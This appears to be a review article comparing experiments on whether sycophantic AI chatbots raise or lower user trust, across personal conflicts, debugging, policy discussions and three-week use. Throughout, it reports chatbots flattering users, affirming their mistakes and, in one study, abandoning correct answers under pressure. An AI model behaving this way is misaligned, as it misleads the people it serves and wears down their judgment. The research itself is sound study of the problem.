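Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested how much agreement people will accept. They used an AI model to write replies, at five levels of agreement, to people describing a conflict. A critical reply challenges the user's view, a neutral one takes no side, an affirmative one gives limited support, a sycophantic one sides with the user and praises them, and a "hyper-sycophantic" one glorifies their perspective. Participants rated how trustworthy, honest and reliable the AI seemed. After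 screening, 501 people had judged replies about personal conflicts and 502 had judged replies about conflicts at work.

People trusted neutral or affirmative replies more than critical or sycophantic ones. Sycophancy reduced trust most clearly in work conflicts and disagreements about tasks. People were more forgiving of it in some conflicts about personal relationships, where the most extreme replies seemed warmer than the merely sycophantic ones.

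This curve could reconcile some results that look contradictory, because an experiment with two chatbots compares only two points on it. Agreement would raise trust if the experiment compared a critical chatbot with a moderately supportive one, but would lower it if the experiment compared a neutral chatbot with a gushing one.

The curve is fairly shallow, though. A rough calculation from the test statistics suggests that the level of validation accounted for about 3% of the variation in trust, against about 25% of the variation in how sycophantic the replies seemed. People noticed flattery much more readily than they lowered their trust because of it. They were also reading replies to someone else's problem instead of chatting about their own. Praise increased along with agreement, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two put them off.

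### Kind of question

The clearest evidence that agreement can raise trust comes from experiments on personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three, with 2,405 participants in total, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

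The researchers measured two kinds of trust with an established questionnaire. A preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) lists the items. Performance trust covers whether the AI is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. Moral trust covers whether it is moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, and whether it has integrity and goodwill. Each is scored from 0 to 7.

In the live conversations, people who talked to the affirming chatbot reported 0.43 points (8%) more performance trust and 0.45 points (9%) more moral trust. In the two experiments with imagined disputes, the estimated increases ranged from 0.47 to 0.68 points. These differences are modest, but they appeared in all three experiments and are in the opposite direction from Carro's result.

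One of the experiments with imagined disputes also varied the tone of the reply, and its result fits the one on driverless cars. Affirmation raised moral trust by 0.57 points less when the reply was warm and human-like than when it was neutral, so the warm tone apparently removed nearly all of the gain. Tone made no clear difference to performance trust.

When a chatbot sides with a user about a family quarrel, the user has no correct answer to check it against. Participants often described the affirming chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and according to the preprint they mentioned objectivity about as often as people whose chatbot had disapproved of them. One possible conclusion is that people trust agreement on personal matters but distrust it where they can check the facts.

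*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on debugging, complicates that explanation. The researchers asked 24 students with basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty prediction programs. Each student used one chatbot that went along with their misconceptions and another that corrected them. The researchers varied only whether the chatbot agreed with the student and did not add flattery. Students could check the outcome by running the program to see how well it performed.

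Students did much worse with the agreeable chatbot. On a scale where 0% is the original program and 100% is a fully repaired one, their programs improved by an average of 5% with the agreeable chatbot and 49% with the corrective one. They spent about 47% of their working time following unhelpful advice from the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% for the corrective one. Yet they did not rate the agreeable chatbot significantly lower for reliability or helpfulness. In interviews, 17 of the 24 students described no difference related to sycophancy, and 12 of those had noticed no difference at all.

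With only 24 students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in perceived reliability. The students did sense that things had gone worse with the agreeable chatbot. They rated it lower on offering alternative ideas and thought they had improved the program less. But some blamed themselves, including one who thought the poor result came from asking uninformed questions.

Being able to check an outcome protects people only if they can trace a failure back to the chatbot. A program can perform badly for many reasons. In Carro's study, half of the participants saw the correct month next to the one their chatbot had just confirmed, which leaves far fewer other explanations for a failure.

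Experienced users describe doing something similar on their own. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users reported spotting sycophancy by noticing effusive praise or contradictory answers, and by testing the chatbot on things they already knew. One gave it weak business ideas to see whether it would object. People who post about sycophancy are presumably better than most at noticing it. The students in the debugging experiment knew too little to run such a test, and their chatbot didn't offer compliments that would have revealed its sycophancy.

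### The comparison model

The experiments compared trust in sycophantic chatbots with trust in very different alternatives. In the live conversations run by Cheng and colleagues, the comparison chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People therefore trusted a chatbot that sided with them more than one that condemned them, but the experiment didn't test whether they would trust it more than an impartial one. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

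Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, assigned 200 people to one of four versions of the same OpenAI model and had them discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. One version had no special instructions, so the model's ordinary behaviour was one of the comparisons. Another version put accuracy before agreement, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic.

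Participants rated their trust in the information and reasoning on a five-point scale. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.73, significantly below the default's 4.26. Taken alone, this result suggests that people penalise a model for not being agreeable enough. Neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the default, which on its own suggests that sycophancy makes no difference to trust.

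The default model's behaviour helps to explain this. In one standard test, a model that didn't favour the user's stated opinion would match it half the time. The accuracy-first version matched it 55% of the time, the default 72% and the strongly sycophantic version 90%. People in the default group were therefore already using a fairly agreeable chatbot.

Suppose that trust rises with agreement until a model agrees about 70% of the time, then levels off. If the default model already agrees at least that often, researchers who compare it with a more sycophantic model would find no effect on trust. If they compared the same sycophantic model with one that agrees half the time, they would find that sycophancy raises trust. Both results would be correct, but a reader who assumed that the control group's model was not sycophantic would misunderstand the first.

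Other explanations are possible. The accuracy-first version was also instructed to be direct and to skip unnecessary praise, so people may have disliked its manner. With about 50 people per version and a single question about trust, the experiment could have missed a small effect of sycophancy. In separate tests, the strongly sycophantic version gave up correct answers very easily, ending with 9% accuracy under repeated pressure, compared with 60% for the default. Participants never saw this happen because they were discussing opinions.

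### Length of use

People might like flattery at first and tire of it later, or the reverse. As part of a set of five studies, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while others used no chatbot. All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone, so the comparison is more about agreement than praise. To make the neutral chatbot, the researchers had to run its replies through the model a second time to remove affirming language, which is further evidence that models tend to side with the user by default.

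People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start than those who used the neutral one, and the feeling grew faster over the three weeks. They also found the conversations more helpful. They still preferred to turn to friends and family for personal advice, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than the neutral group's. Feeling understood accounted for much of this difference, while feeling more certain did not.

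The researchers do not report how trust in the chatbot changed. They did ask participants beforehand how much they trusted AI advice, and this prior trust made no difference to the main effects. Willingness to seek advice is related to trust, but people may go back to a chatbot because it is pleasant to talk to. In another of the five studies, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

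There is no sign that three weeks of agreement put people off, at least when they discussed personal problems with a chatbot that didn't gush. This doesn't establish whether repeated use would help people notice that a chatbot gets facts wrong, because these participants had no correct answers to compare with the replies they received.

### Where Carro's study falls

The table sets Carro's experiment beside the later ones.

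| Study | Agreeable chatbot | Compared with | Subject | Exposure | Trust in the agreeable chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro | Extreme agreement with praise | Standard ChatGPT | Facts | Under 30 minutes | Lower |
| Sun | Agreement with or without praise | Balanced chatbots | Driverless cars | About 6 minutes | Small indirect effects in both directions |
| Yu and Rau | Mild to extreme validation | Critical and neutral replies | Personal and work conflicts | Written replies | Higher when mild, lower when extreme |
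| Cheng and colleagues | Affirmation of the user's actions | Disapproving replies | Personal conflicts | One reply or one conversation | Higher |
| Bo and colleagues | Agreement without added flattery | A corrective chatbot | Debugging | About 15 minutes | No significant difference in rated reliability |
| Naveed and Fain | Mild or strong sycophancy | Default and accuracy-first versions | Policy opinions | Three short conversations | No significant difference from the default |
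| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirmation in an ordinary tone | Neutral and challenging chatbots | Personal advice | Three weeks | No result reported |

Carro's design combined most of the conditions under which one would expect agreement to backfire. Her chatbot praised users overtly and agreed with them completely, which puts it at the far end of the scale used by Yu and Rau. The questions had right answers, and half of the participants saw those answers. Her comparison was a default model, as in the policy discussions, but standard ChatGPT could simply answer questions such as when Napoleon died. Its users also don't seem to have been told to ask it to consider their beliefs, so it had little to agree with. It was closer to an accurate source than to the agreeable default model in the policy discussions.

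The effect of the single short session is harder to judge. Participants had little time to get used to the chatbot's manner, but also few chances to catch it in an error. The three-week study doesn't show which matters more, because it dealt with personal advice and reported no trust results.

The evidence is stronger for the effects of tone, degree and the comparison model than for the effect of question type. Experiments varied the first three directly, though usually along with something else, but none of those covered here gave people the same chatbot for both factual and personal questions. Question type may well explain why Carro's results and those of Cheng and colleagues point in opposite directions. But their experiments also differed in how much praise participants got, what the comparison group used and which questionnaire people filled in, so comparing them only suggests this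 explanation.

In both the debugging study and Carro's experiment, the agreeable chatbot confirmed people's mistakes on a task with a checkable result, but only Carro's participants clearly lost trust in it. Plausible reasons include the overt praise, the answer reveal, and the fact that a wrong date is easier to blame on a chatbot than a badly performing program. The debugging study was also so small that the difference may partly be chance.
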